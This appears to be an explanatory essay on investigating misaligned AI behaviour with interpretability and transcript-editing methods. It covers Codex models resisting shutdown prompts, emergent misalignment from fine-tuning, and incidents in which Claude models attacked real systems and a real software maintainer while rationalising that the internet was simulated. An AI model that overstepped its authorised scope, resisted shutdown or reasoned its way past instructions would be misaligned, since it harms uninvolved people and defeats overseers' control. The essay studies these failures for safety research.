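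In Palisade's later results, OpenAI Codex models occasionally resisted even a clear prompt, so confusion about priority can't be the whole explanation for their behaviour. It may still be right for Gemini, since two models can do the same thing for different reasons. One possible explanation for Codex is that its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but testing that would require experiments on the training itself. Interpretability tools might help, because researchers could give the same model the same prompt many times and compare how its reasoning differs between the runs where it complies and those where it resists.

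Rewording a prompt also leaves the model as it was. A user who writes the ambiguous version next week should expect the old behaviour.

### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

A more lasting correction changes what the model learns. Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour. For instance, a model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice may start recommending crimes to people who ask how to make money.

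In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used an SAE to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. They found features that had become more active and steered with them to see which changed the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The bad examples probably trained the model to imitate a kind of character it had already learned to represent, one that behaves badly on every subject.

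SAEs were useful here because nobody had to guess in advance that a persona was involved. But a careful reader of the models' reasoning might have guessed it anyway, since some misaligned reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought. OpenAI restored the misaligned model's alignment by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples, without using the SAE feature. The company had also caused the misalignment on purpose, so it already knew which training data was responsible.

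Concept ablation, the method that Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang developed in the project on misleading cues, deletes the directions for an unwanted concept at every step of the fine-tuning. If v is such a direction with length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Deleting the direction v = (0, 1) from h = (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). The model can no longer lower its training loss by relying more on v, so it has to learn the task in another way. After training, the researchers stop deleting the direction and the model runs normally. In tests on emergent misalignment, this method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without any change to the data, and the model still learned the narrow task.

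The researchers needed to recognise which directions were relevant, but not to trace how the network used them. A developer who can add a few hundred good examples should probably try that simpler method first. Concept ablation is more valuable when every available example contains the misleading cue, but it still requires someone to suspect which concept the model shouldn't learn.

### What Claude wrote and what it did

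The emergent misalignment experiments began with a known cause. In September 2026, Anthropic had to start without one when it assessed the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In all seven evaluation runs involved, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models regularly called the internet a simulation in their chain of thought, so they appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its September assessment, and now regrets having drawn firm conclusions about the model's beliefs from the model's statements alone. It thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

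Further black-box experiments provided most of the evidence for this change. To study the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the researchers showed each result the model had received from its tools, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for only 1% of its actions during the incident. The model could recognise the evidence, but something about the context had changed how it interpreted it.

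The researchers then used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in the transcript after editing what it sees. When they added evidence that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its assigned environment in about 45% of runs, much as it did without the edit. When they added an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never followed the original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

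A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues partly because it has already been continuing.

Claude Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation. It had acknowledged that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this by changing one thing at a time:

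| Change to the transcript | Runs that still acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying access isn't permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the activity that remained after the notice was reading data or public pages. The comparison, which required no knowledge of the model's internals, shows that the model's behaviour depended on whether it had been told the target was off limits, and hardly at all on whether the target was real.

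Resampling also has weaknesses. The edited transcript usually already contains harmful actions, which may push the model towards more of them, and another model has to make up the tool responses. Anthropic trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is a little surprising after July. Comparisons between edited transcripts seem more persuasive, since they don't require the model to know or honestly report its reasons.

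### What the activations added

Resampling can show what changes a model's behaviour, but not whether the model meant what it wrote. To investigate that, Anthropic used two internal tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the template lens (T-lens). The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a collection of texts.

When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the T-lens found elevated signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model hadn't written any such words. The difference may reflect unspoken doubt, but it is far too small to show whether the model had doubts in any individual case. If the two sets of text were equally long, about 59% of the positive readings would come from the passages about a simulation, compared with 50%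 for an uninformative tool.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA's description included some indication that the environment was real. In one example, the model wrote about a "simulated internet" while the NLA described the network as real. Anthropic removed one source of error by excluding cases where the surrounding text questioned the simulation. However, it reported no control for the 19%, such as the rate in a transcript where the environment really was simulated. A control matters because NLAs invent details, and an NLA might add the word "real" when describing a convincing website.

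Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions. It counted an answer only if at least three of five NLA samples showed the signal on ten or more tokens. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, 103 (4%) met this standard. Some descriptions referred to the model "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may have been summarising the text rather than exposing a motive. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and calls the results inconclusive on their own.

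A second model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, provided a partial control. In 225 of 300 answers, it said that it wouldn't proceed if it knew its target was real. It then carried on in 210 of them, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of those 210 showed a stable rationalisation signal, and Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the comparison consisted only of the remaining 15 of the 225 answers, it is very weak evidence, because at a rate of 10 in 210, 15 answers would contain no signal about 48% of the time by chance. Answers in which the model stopped also contain no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only summarised the text would produce the same contrast.

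A better control would have the model write an equally one-sided argument when it had no stake in the outcome, perhaps on behalf of a character in a story. If the NLA's output still included a "justification for continuing", the signal would be weak evidence about the model's motives.

Simpler methods led to the same conclusion. Just after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. Later in the transcript, this fell to almost zero. When the researchers described a question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the model acknowledged harm 27% of the time, up from 13%. Together, these results make a good case that something besides the evidence influenced the model's answers, though neither proves that it was insincere. The internal tools supported that case but added little to it.

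The internal analyses were also useful because, with one exception, they found no evidence that the internal research model was withholding doubts. The exception was a consistent rationalisation signal that the NLAs showed at one point in the model's original reasoning, after it had established that its internet access was real. The lack of other evidence fits the model's behaviour, since it tested its surroundings at length and readily admitted bias when questioned. But this is weak reassurance, because nobody knows how often these tools miss hidden doubts.

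### The AISI testing incident

In July 2026, UK AISI found that models in its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic and AISI both investigated the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

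In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the model by changing the text it read. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the system periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

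After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

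The chain of thought offered a partial explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 justifications they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though human programmers also use these. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and its account closely matches Anthropic's explanation of the earlier Mythos 5 incident. The agreement is more convincing because AISI used different transcripts and edited them in a different way, though the two organisations shared findings on this case.

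The text-based method failed on GPT-6 Astra, which recognised the simulation so often that the researchers could not trust the results and left it out of these experiments. They also suspect that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refrained from attacking partly because it noticed that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic had a related problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

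Steering was meant to solve this problem for Sonnet 4.5. An investigator could suppress a model's representation of being in a simulation, then repeat the edits to the transcript. This would combine the strengths of both approaches but would need the same controls, because a vector that also weakened the model's caution would make every replay look worse than the real incident.

### From an explanation to a cure

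"Biased reasoning" describes what Mythos 5 did and predicts some of what it would do in similar situations, but it doesn't explain why training produced a model that reasons this way. Anthropic searched its training data and its production models back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, so the training environments don't seem to have rewarded it directly.

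Anthropic had more success with Claude Opus 4.6, where NLAs helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trace replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples. A general habit of favouring convenient conclusions may have no such specific source. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they can't test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

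Adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that Anthropic had kept separate from training, even though the root cause was unknown. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The added environments may account for some of that difference. Anthropic still doesn't know which components produce the bias and can't say when it might return.

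A mechanistic account could be useful here. The momentum effect is narrow and easy to reproduce, so researchers could try to trace how a model's own recent actions outweigh an instruction from three turns earlier. If they found the mechanism, they could check for it in each new model instead of waiting for another incident. Circuit tracing isn't ready for such long transcripts, but it might work on a shortened version of the scenario. Lindsey says that his team has invested significantly in both incident investigations, and that such work often depends on finding which parts of the context drove a model's decisions. So far, editing transcripts has been the better way to identify them.

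One of the simplest and most effective changes was to let the internal research model end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model had originally begun looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. When Anthropic replayed that moment with the new instructions, the model gave up within four turns every time. When Anthropic offered the same option after the model had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of runs.
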